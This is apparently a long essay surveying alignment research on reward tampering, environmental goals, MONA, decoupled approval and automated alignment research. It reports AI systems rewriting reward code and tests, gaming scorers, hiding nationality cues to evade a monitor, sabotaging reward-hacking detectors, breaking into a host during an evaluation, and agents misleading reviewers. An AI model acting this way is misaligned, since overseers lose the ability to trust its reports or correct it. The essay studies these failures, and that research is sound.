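Developers have since done much as the essay suggested. They added reinforcement learning to pretrained models, and many dropped the KL penalty that had kept the result close to the imitator. This is good evidence that developers will move beyond imitation when doing so improves performance and seems harmless. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if they believed the stronger system was dangerous.

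Coordination could overcome the objection. If every developer able to build the stronger system agreed not to, and each could check that the others were complying, a safe imitator would not have to compete with it. The agreement would have to cover everyone with enough computing power, because a single developer who broke it could bring the danger back. It would be easier to keep if imitators were nearly as good as the stronger system, so work that narrows the gap is useful even if the gap never closes.

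### Where human-level work is enough

Developers also have less reason to go beyond imitation in tasks where better-than-human work adds little value. Once a transcript is fully accurate, for example, a more capable system can only produce it faster or more cheaply. In scientific research or financial trading, by contrast, a system that outperforms the best people could be worth far more than one that equals them. Developers could therefore still have a reason to build something stronger even if a safe imitator took over a large share of ordinary work.

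But an imitator may be useful even if it doesn't outperform its rivals. Hubinger lists three ways a safe system could reduce overall risk: by showing how to build safe advanced AI, by helping with alignment research, or by giving its owners a decisive advantage they could use to reduce the risk. Only the last clearly requires the system to outperform its rivals. Developers could use imitators of alignment researchers to work out how to make stronger systems safe, and hold back those systems in the meantime.

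This plan avoids the commercial part of the objection, but not the technical part. There are few alignment researchers to learn from, and even fewer complete records of how they work. Progress in alignment is hard to check automatically, so developers could not run thousands of attempts and keep the one that succeeded. The imitators would also have to finish before someone else built the stronger system. At 27 person-years per day, a one-month lead would give them about 800 person-years of research, but only if they could learn from their work as human researchers do.

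## Goals about the world rather than the sensors

When developers go beyond imitation, they reward a system for its results, which they observe through cameras, test programs and people. In the sandwich task from 2016, a fake that fools the camera, the scale and the human gets the same reward as a real sandwich. Better sensors are harder to fool, but Taylor and colleagues did not expect improving sensors to scale to highly capable systems. They sketched a way to define the goal in terms of the system's own model of the world.

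### A sandwich, a picture and a delusion box

The sketch assumes a system that has learned a model of the world, in which a state S is a long list of numbers describing how things are. A person puts a sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the designers record the state the system then believes the world to be in. This is the goal state G. A *feature map* φ compresses each state into a few numbers, and the utility of a state is

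U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²,

the squared distance between its features and those of G, with a minus sign. The closer the features are to those of G, the higher the utility.

Whether this approach works depends on the choice of φ. In state A, there is a real sandwich in the room. In state B, the system has put a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and has tricked the human into pressing the button. The sensors give the same readings in both states, so if φ only summarized current readings, A and B would have the same utility.

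But later readings can differ. If the system moves the camera, the picture in B looks flat, while the sandwich in A still looks like a sandwich. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest choosing φ so that a simple function of φ(S) predicts what the system would observe after various future actions. Such a φ plausibly has to distinguish A from B. Suppose φ is a single number, with the invented values φ(G) = 10, φ(A) = 9 and φ(B) = 2. Then U(A) = −1 and U(B) = −64, so the system prefers the real sandwich in A.

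Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied idealized agents that can rewrite their own inputs, an ability they called the *delusion box*. According to LessWrong's wiki page on the delusion box, a reinforcement learner would replace its inputs with whatever signals the maximum reward, regardless of the effect on the outside world, because its utility depends only on those inputs.

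In the sandwich task, let C be a state where the system has unplugged the camera and the scale and connected itself to a virtual room that contains a virtual sandwich. The sandwich still looks right wherever the system moves the virtual camera. If the simulation is perfect, C leads to the same observations as A whatever the system does next. A φ chosen to predict observations may then give C the same value (9) and utility as A. Taylor and colleagues see no clear reason for a system to build a virtual world when making a sandwich is easier, but they think it would be more likely to do so if the real task were very difficult.

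To repair this, they suggest taking into account how the system got there. In a state C′, just before it enters the virtual room, the system could still turn back and see an empty table. C′ therefore predicts different observations than A does, and its features should be far from A's. Let φ(C′) = 2. For φ(C) to be 9, φ would have to jump by 7 in one step. If the designers allow only *slow features*, which here change by at most 1 per step, φ(C) is at most 3 and U(C) is at most −49.

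With these numbers, though, the system could stay in the virtual room for six more steps while φ climbed to 9, because no later observation would contradict the appearance of a sandwich. The designers also can't make φ change arbitrarily slowly, because it has to change when someone puts down a real sandwich, which takes a few seconds. Taylor and colleagues say the idea is worth exploring but still needs to be formalized and tested.

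### The world-state and the prior

Daniel Dewey in 2011 and Bill Hibbard in 2012 proposed more general agents that learn a utility function over states of the world. According to Taylor and colleagues, designers of such an agent have to specify the form of a world-state, a prior over utility functions, and a model of how utility functions and events produce observations. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter made the model easier to specify in 2016 by showing that in some cases an agent can treat its reward as evidence about the utility function instead of as a direct measure of success. Designers still have to specify the form of the world-state and the prior.

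The form of the world-state determines what a goal can refer to. If a state lists the position of every particle, the designers have to work out which particles make up the sandwich. If it is a compressed forecast of camera pictures, it may not represent the sandwich at all. With a goal state G, the designers don't have to define a sandwich, but U(S) also counts every other difference from G that φ records. If φ tracks the daylight, or where the person stood when putting the sandwich down, the system has a reason to recreate those too.

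The prior matters because ordinary training data cannot correct it. Suppose an agent starts with three-to-one odds that its goal is "the sensors should show food" rather than "there should be food in the room". Each training example with a real sandwich fits both goals equally well, so after a thousand of them the odds are still three to one. The odds would change only if the data included a fake sandwich that people had recognised as fake.

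### Two paths from an action to a false reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) addresses the narrower question of when an agent has a reason to interfere with its own reward. It uses *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. An agent can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward. If such a path exists, the agent may have a reason to tamper, but without one it has none, however capable it is.

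In the sandwich task, the robot is supposed to put food in the room, the camera takes a picture of it, and a program computes the reward from the picture. The robot could get the reward without any food in two ways. It could rewrite the program that computes the reward, which Everitt and colleagues call *reward function tampering*. It could also hold up a photograph to the camera so that the picture no longer shows what is in the room, which they call *input tampering*.

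#### Protecting the reward function

Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward function tampering with a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward settings wrongly start at +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can avoid the user, or flip the settings itself by standing on certain tiles. The researchers worked out the best policy for five kinds of agent.

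| Agent | Best policy in the grid world |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learner | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current reward function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores later changes | Leaves the settings alone, doesn't avoid the user and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence about the intended reward | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |
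| Uses the reward function it would have received if it had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts that the user would have rewarded diamonds and collects them |

An agent that judges every plan by its current reward function gains nothing from rewriting that function, because the new version will not be used to score the plan. But if it foresees that a correction would change its later actions, it has a reason to prevent the correction. An agent that plans as if it would always keep its current reward function has no such reason. Everitt and colleagues' argument also depends on some assumptions, for instance that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, an agent that could win others' cooperation by showing them a friendlier reward function would have a reason to change its own.

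Agents that learn about the intended reward can prepare for a correction, but they also have an incentive to seek more information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might forcefully interrogate the user. An agent that treats corrections as evidence also needs a prior over reward functions and an assumption about how the user's corrections relate to the intended reward. It cannot learn that relation from data because it never observes the intended reward. The designers therefore have to supply that assumption, which was also a gap in the 2016 proposals.

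#### Protecting the inputs

In a second grid world, the agent can add fake diamonds to its camera feed. A reward function with access to the complete history of actions and observations could give reward only for the exact moves that collect real diamonds. A tamper-proof reward therefore exists, but designers who already knew those moves could program the agent to make them.

Hibbard's more practical idea, from 2012, is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world rather than on what the camera shows. An agent that has stuck a fake diamond on its lens knows that the goal area is still empty, so its reward stays the same. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that this requires an accurate model of the world, but that an agent without one has more basic problems, since it may mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself.

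Rewarding beliefs comes closest to the environmental goal of 2016, but it works only under two conditions. The reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The beliefs must also track the real diamonds. Tracking them helps a model trained to predict observations only if some later observation could reveal where they are. This second condition holds in the grid world, where the agent can clear its lens, but fails in a delusion box that the agent never leaves, for the same reason that φ failed to distinguish the virtual sandwich from the real one.

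A remedy for one kind of tampering may do nothing about the other. Christiano and colleagues note that the planner in their diamond vault already optimizes its current reward function, but a picture in front of the camera fools it anyway. Everitt and colleagues show that several of their remedies can be combined, but leave open how to specify a good reward function.

### Approval for an action the agent does not take

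Everitt and colleagues reasoned about ideal agents, whereas *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) changed a training algorithm to remove the incentive to tamper, and tested it on neural networks. The agent learns from approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action is in the long run. Normally the agent is rated on the action it takes, so if that action corrupts the rating, the corrupted rating can reinforce it. In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks for a rating of the other, and learns only from that rating.

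Suppose an agent is equally likely to pick an apple or push the display that shows its ratings. Picking the apple has a true rating of 1, while pushing the display has a true rating of 0 but adds 10 to whatever the display shows. In normal training, picking the apple earns 1 and pushing the display earns 10. With decoupling, the agent pushes the display half the time whichever action it asks about, so both ratings rise by 5 on average. Picking the apple then gets 6 and pushing the display gets 5, so the agent learns to pick apples.

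More generally, let a be the action taken, k the action the agent asks about, δ(s, k) the true rating of k in state s, and c the amount that tampering adds to the rating. For a policy π, the average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇log π(k | s)].

The term with c disappears because c depends on a and not on k, and the average of ∇log π(k | s) is zero.

In the main experiment, an agent collects apples in a simulated 3D world. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, so the agent can change its own score by moving the blocks. Uesato and colleagues trained agents with two standard methods, policy gradients and Q-learning.

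| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent cannot reach | 6% | 14.8 |

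The decoupled policy-gradient agent did as well as could be expected, since even the agent with a secure reward disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes. Most of the reduction in tampering came from approval. An approval-trained agent has no reason to seek out the blocks, although it tampers with them if it comes across them on its way to the apples. The detector caught all the tampering by an earlier agent, but an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

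The supervisor in this experiment was a network trained on the true rewards, so the agent received accurate ratings from the start. Uesato and colleagues assume accurate approval. They also assume that tampering changes all ratings by the same amount, which they consider too strong for many real settings. Decoupled approval removes a robot's incentive to hold down the reward button, but not its incentive to persuade people that a fake sandwich is food, because that raises the rating of one particular action. Decoupling also makes the supervisor's job harder, because it has to rate actions whose results nobody sees.

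### Planning only as far as the overseer can follow

Some tampering takes several steps, such as blocking a camera now to collect more reward later. An ordinary learner values an action by adding up the rewards that follow,

rᵢ + γ·rᵢ₊₁ + γ²·rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where γ, at most 1, discounts later rewards. This gives it a reason to block the camera. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replaced all the later rewards with an overseer's forecast. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, rewards step i with

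rᵢ + approvalᵢ,

where approvalᵢ is how much the overseer expects the step to help in the future. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer. Using a causal influence diagram, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does still have an incentive to influence the approval it receives for the current step.

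One of their three experiments is close to the sandwich problem. An agent in a grid world has to push one of two blocks into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. Each block is worth 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. If the honest route takes 10 steps and blocking the camera to push in both blocks takes 25 (invented figures), the agent scores 0.90 for the honest route and 1.75 for the trick. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera. The MONA agent did not, because blocking the camera loses 0.01 points and brings no approval. The overseer doesn't have to recognize that blocking the camera is tampering, as long as the overseer doesn't mistake it for progress.

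The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. Ordinary training led the model to write correct but trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. When trained with MONA, the model got a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

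In the other, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but this probably didn't teach the model to hide it, because the model still used tone when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty.

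The forecast must not depend on what actually happens. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the trained model learned to influence that copy through tone, and the hidden signals returned. MONA therefore removes an incentive to tamper by making the reward depend less on the state of the world, so the agent learns to take steps that look good in advance, whether or not they work.

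MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo won a game partly through a move that top players at first took for a blunder, and MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as a program that recognizes the expected tests and returns stored answers. Farquhar and colleagues think current systems probably don't need MONA, and they propose it for systems whose plans people can no longer judge.

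### Tampering by language models

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) is about detecting tampering rather than removing the incentive to tamper. It introduces four text datasets in which each example has several measurements of one outcome. In one dataset, a short program starts with a "Diamond" object in a list. A thief may remove it, and other code may change the function that prints the list so that it still shows a diamond. Developers have correct labels only for simple examples without tampering. The task is to tell real successes from faked ones when every measurement is positive.

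One of their methods uses failed attempts at tampering. If some measurements show a diamond and others don't, someone has probably tried to tamper and missed a sensor. The researchers can train a probe to recognize these cases from the model's internals, then use it to check for the same signs where the measurements all agree. This method worked best on stories about an AI that fakes its profits, though still far from perfectly. On the set closest to ordinary practice, where the task is to tell whether a program that passes its tests is correct, no method did much better than the simple baselines. The researchers wrote or generated all the tampering themselves, so these tests don't show whether training would lead a model to tamper.

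In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on, from flattering a user to marking unfinished checklist items as done. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model had not been trained to edit its reward, but it rewrote this code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model without this training never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials.

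Cheating soon became common in ordinary evaluations. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had hacked its score in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, or about 30%. On a broader set of software tasks, the rate was 0.7%. METR thought the rates differed probably because the scoring method was visible to o3 in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted this kind of strategy, it answered no every time.

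In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where those methods worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways the training had not rewarded. When asked to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

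In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR inferred this motive from the agents' behaviour and reasoning, so it is less certain than the break-in itself. Learning how a scorer works is not reward tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it, because it changes neither the reward function nor its inputs. Their remedies would leave the motive in place, since an agent that is unsure what earns reward has a reason to find out.

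### Removing an incentive and supplying a goal

If the sandwich robot trains with both MONA and decoupled approval, it no longer gains by seizing the button or by blocking the camera to earn more later. But the design turns the problem of environmental goals back into informed oversight, because the robot's reward is still a person's opinion of its next action. If the person would approve of the fake because it looks like food, making the fake is the robot's best action.

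Friedl and colleagues point out that developers can reward only what they observe, so a causal influence diagram of this difficulty cannot have an arrow running directly from a hidden fact, such as whether the sandwich is real, to the reward.

The experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues suggests that incentives on one task do not determine how a system will behave on others. The model earned reward by cheating whether or not it had permission, but its behavior on other tasks was very different depending on whether permission had been given. Farquhar and colleagues similarly caution that a model trained with MONA may have picked up a tendency to hack from some other source, and that removing the incentive will not remove the tendency.

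Removing the incentive still helps a system that already has a good goal. Ordinary training in the apple world rewarded moving the blocks so heavily that the agent almost stopped collecting apples. A robot whose goal was to have food in the room could lose that goal in the same way, and decoupled approval would protect it as long as the person could recognize real food. o3's answers to METR suggest that a model can already distinguish what its user wants from what raises its score, but o3 still pursued the score.

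## Whether experiments on easier versions count as progress

When nobody can yet test a problem directly, researchers can study an *empirical proxy*, a measurable experiment that stands in for it. For example, Uesato and colleagues built the world their agent acted in, so they could count how often it tampered with its reward. Burns and colleagues kept the correct labels and used them to tell when a strong student beat its weak supervisor. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about the original problem from success on a proxy.

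### What an experiment leaves out

The 2016 problems are hard because nobody has the right answers to check against, the system may try to mislead its overseer, and it may be more capable than the overseer. To measure results, researchers usually have to remove at least one of these difficulties by using questions with known answers, planting a secret in the model themselves, or studying a model that has no reason to deceive.

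Critics object that a method may work on an easier version of a problem only because of what that version leaves out. For example, the human simulator from ELK correctly answers every question that people can answer, so it will get full marks on any test made of such questions, however long the test is.

MIRI's *2018 Update* objects more broadly that even if researchers made major strides in measuring and improving the robustness of current systems, MIRI expected an advanced system built on similar principles to still be too opaque to align. It preferred what it called *deconfusion*, learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Its example is infinity, which even the best mathematicians of 1700 could not reason about coherently. MIRI thought existing ideas about "optimization" and "aiming" a system were similarly confused. If so, researchers may get a precise number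 from an experiment based on these ideas without knowing what it measures.

A more recent objection concerns false confidence. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to align their successors. They worry that, even without sabotage by the agents, the research will look compelling but contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. They set aside the case where the research finds no solution, because people would then at least know that they had failed. A good score on a proxy could add to people's confidence in the research without making such errors less likely.

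The best reply is that theorems are about easier versions of the problems too. The first debate theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, and the guarantee for an imitator that asks for help assumes that one of its hypotheses describes the human exactly. Anyone who rejects experiments because they simplify the problem should be equally wary of these proofs. A theorem does have the advantage that its assumptions are written down, whereas experimenters can leave something out without realizing it.

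### What happened to the theoretical work

Taylor's account of the 2016 agenda helps explain why so many researchers turned to experiments. About a year after the paper, she wrote in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (AAMLS stands for the paper's title) that progress had been slow. She officially led the agenda but had mostly worked on other things. Her one concrete line of work, on ambiguous training data, looked like a dead end in retrospect.

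She thought the main reason was that the problems were very difficult. She had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, though she had no strong intuition about how to solve them. The problems also lacked a clear standard for a solution. For environmental goals, she wasn't sure the problem had a recognizable mathematical statement.

This weakens the complaint that experimenters replaced a well-defined problem with an easier one. But Taylor came to think that essential safety problems, including environmental goals, were philosophically hard, so attempts to formalize present ideas would fail because the ideas were confused. She expected a solution to need perspectives nobody had yet, and she did not conclude that the field should run more experiments. She also said she had a personal bias towards theory and did not know whether the whole field should share it.

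MIRI's main research after 2017 was a separate project that included experiments. Its researchers built software to test their intuitions and looked for a basis for AI, other than training by gradient descent, that would be transparent from the start. They kept the technical details private. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He was uncertain whether the cause was the implementation, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most other proposals.

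MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned towards governance and raising awareness in 2023. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* lists public communication and policy change as the organisation's new top priority. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI called it very unlikely that the alignment field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It planned to keep funding some technical research, but had become more pessimistic that this work would succeed unless policy gave the field more time. According to a footnote in the update, Soares and Yudkowsky both think humanity should enhance human intelligence before it attempts technical alignment. Their objection therefore applies to theoretical work as much as to proxies.

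### What experiments have added

The clearest success for proxies is the discovery of obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano found them by watching people debate physics questions, a far easier setting than overseeing a superhuman system. The problem did not appear in the 2018 theorem, which assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw in an argument. The discovery prompted new theoretical work that led to prover-estimator debate.

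This example also suggests that failure on an easier version is more informative than success. If a method cannot handle the easy case, it will probably not handle the hard one. ARC's worst-case approach to ELK relies on this reasoning when it rejects a training strategy that would fail on a single simple, imagined predictor. But the reasoning holds only if the easier version is easier in every way. Debate failed to help judges in some early tests, perhaps because the debaters were poor at debating, and more capable models might have done better.

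Another argument for experiments is that people can use the resulting methods now and correct them. When Kenton and colleagues found that long criticisms were fooling their judge, they limited the length and the training worked. Such a correction is possible only if somebody notices the error. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano describes a future where AI systems do nearly all important cognitive work. People might then be unsure whether things were going well, and if they found that things were going badly, the systems could stop them from taking the work back. An experimenter can answer that this is a reason to find as many errors as possible beforehand, but some may appear only then.

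Both sides can also quote the 2016 paper. Taylor and colleagues wanted to highlight machine-learning topics that "appear tractable today", and in a talk for MIRI, Taylor modelled future systems by imagining that current ones had become better at their tasks, so experiments on current models fit the agenda. But Taylor and colleagues also wrote that they would have strong guarantees in mind even for toy problems. For example, a KWIK learner that sorts points in a plane does a trivial task, but it makes no errors if its assumptions hold. Most later experiments use a realistic model and report an average score rather than a guarantee.

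Few organizations have kept to one side of this question. ARC moved from imagined counterexamples to tests on small trained networks. Google DeepMind researchers proposed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer judge, then tested it on tasks where people could still judge the plans. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published their weak-to-strong experiments with a list of ways the experiments might be too easy. The safety case sketched for the UK AI Security Institute relies on both theorems and experiments. Some work on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* doesn't need an easier version of the problem, because it studies how current models behave. One example is a finding that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

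### How a change of meaning turned experiments into proxies

The same experiment can test one problem directly and serve as a proxy for another, as the history of the term "scalable oversight" shows. In 2016, the term meant supervision with expensive feedback. An experiment that hides most of an agent's rewards tests that problem directly on a small scale, because a real designer could also pay for a few thorough evaluations.

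By April 2026, Anthropic was using "scalable oversight" to mean the alignment of models smarter than people. Under this definition, an experiment with hidden labels is only a proxy, because nobody would have those labels in the real case.

Current usage is inconsistent too. Anthropic presented its automated search for weak-to-strong methods as work on scalable oversight, even though a server scored the methods against correct labels. Four months later, Anthropic researchers in another study cited scalable oversight as an example of a task that is hard to supervise, unlike problems that benchmarks can measure. Jiaxin Wen worked on both projects. A claim of progress on scalable oversight can therefore refer to either the experiment or the problem it represents.

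### Three tests for a proxy

A useful easier version should keep what makes the original problem hard. For informed oversight, the system must know something its evaluator doesn't and be able to gain by hiding it. The researchers may know the right answers, as long as the method being tested doesn't use them. The debate training by Kenton and colleagues meets this standard fairly well, because the model was rewarded for convincing a judge who could be fooled, and the researchers used the correct answers only to check the results. Burns and colleagues' best result on reward modelling does worse, because they needed correct labels to know when to stop training.

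*Failure on the proxy should count against the method.* As an invented example, suppose a method has a 20% chance of solving the original problem. If 95% of methods that would solve the problem pass the proxy, and 90% of methods that wouldn't solve it also pass, then passing raises the chance only to 21%. If just 30% of the methods that wouldn't solve it pass, passing raises the chance to 44%. Passing is therefore weak evidence if nearly every method passes, or if researchers can blame every failure on the small size of the model.

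Finally, *results at one level of capability should predict results at the next*. Gao and colleagues did something similar when their curve for best-of-n sampling correctly predicted results far beyond the data they had fitted it to, but they were predicting the effect of more optimization rather than of a more capable system. In the weak-to-strong chess experiments, the recovered share of the performance gap shrank as the student models grew, so the result at one size would have overestimated the result at the next. Even predictions that had been reliable could fail once systems surpass the people who evaluate them.

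### A case: agents that search for alignment fixes

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents could find training methods that make other models behave better. They later revised the paper and narrowed its title to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

The experiments covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent described its proposed method in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it. The rules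 banned using benchmark data or training examples written by a stronger model.

#### How the study scored a method

Each failure had three to five benchmarks that the agents could try to improve. The score on a benchmark b was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the model's score before training and 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 50%, 50% and 12.5% of the gap on three benchmarks, its geometric mean is about 31%, compared with an ordinary average of 37.5%. If it leaves one benchmark unimproved, its total is zero, so an agent can't succeed by working on only the easiest one. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

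Another benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested whether the improvement carried over. The last check was Petri, a tool that stages conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

#### What the agents achieved

For all ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and almost always improved the results in Petri. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

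Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap and the best human idea closed 20%. But the people had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top-scoring one would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the comparison as direct.

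In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% in Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score in this trial, so the score was no longer an independent check.

#### How the study does on the three tests

The study leaves out the hard part of the 2016 problems, and Chen and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They chose failures that benchmarks can already measure, which they contrast with scalable oversight and ELK. One reason they give is the argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research is safer when its success doesn't depend on fallible human judgement. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the revision, they refer only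 to benchmarks and evaluations specified in advance, which is more accurate because people choose the benchmarks and a language model grades some of the answers.

The agents also relied heavily on published research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier work. For power seeking, 95% used a standard method of training on preferences. An agent working on ELK would have no such body of successful methods to draw on.

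The study does better on the second test. The unseen benchmark and Petri could both have shown that a method did nothing more than score well, and the runs with a single benchmark show that this can happen. But a failure would have been evidence against a particular fix for a known problem, and little evidence about whether agents can solve problems that nobody knows how to score.

The evidence on the third test is limited. The methods still worked on somewhat larger models, but these were all much weaker than the agents that designed the methods. The trial on Opus 4.8 used a stronger model, but Sonnet 5 ran a new search, so the trial did not test a prediction from the small models. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

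The study comes closest to informed oversight when it checks whether the agents cheated, since they could gain by misleading their evaluators. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In 10, it imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned step; some cases involved more than one. None of the flagged methods was among those reported as best. However, the 2.4% includes only the cheating the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues say the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

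They also propose work that would come closer to passing the third test. Developers could train a model to forecast which new failures will appear in the next generation of systems, using only information available from the current one. The model would train on examples from earlier generations, and developers could check its forecasts against each new release, at least for failures that people can recognize.
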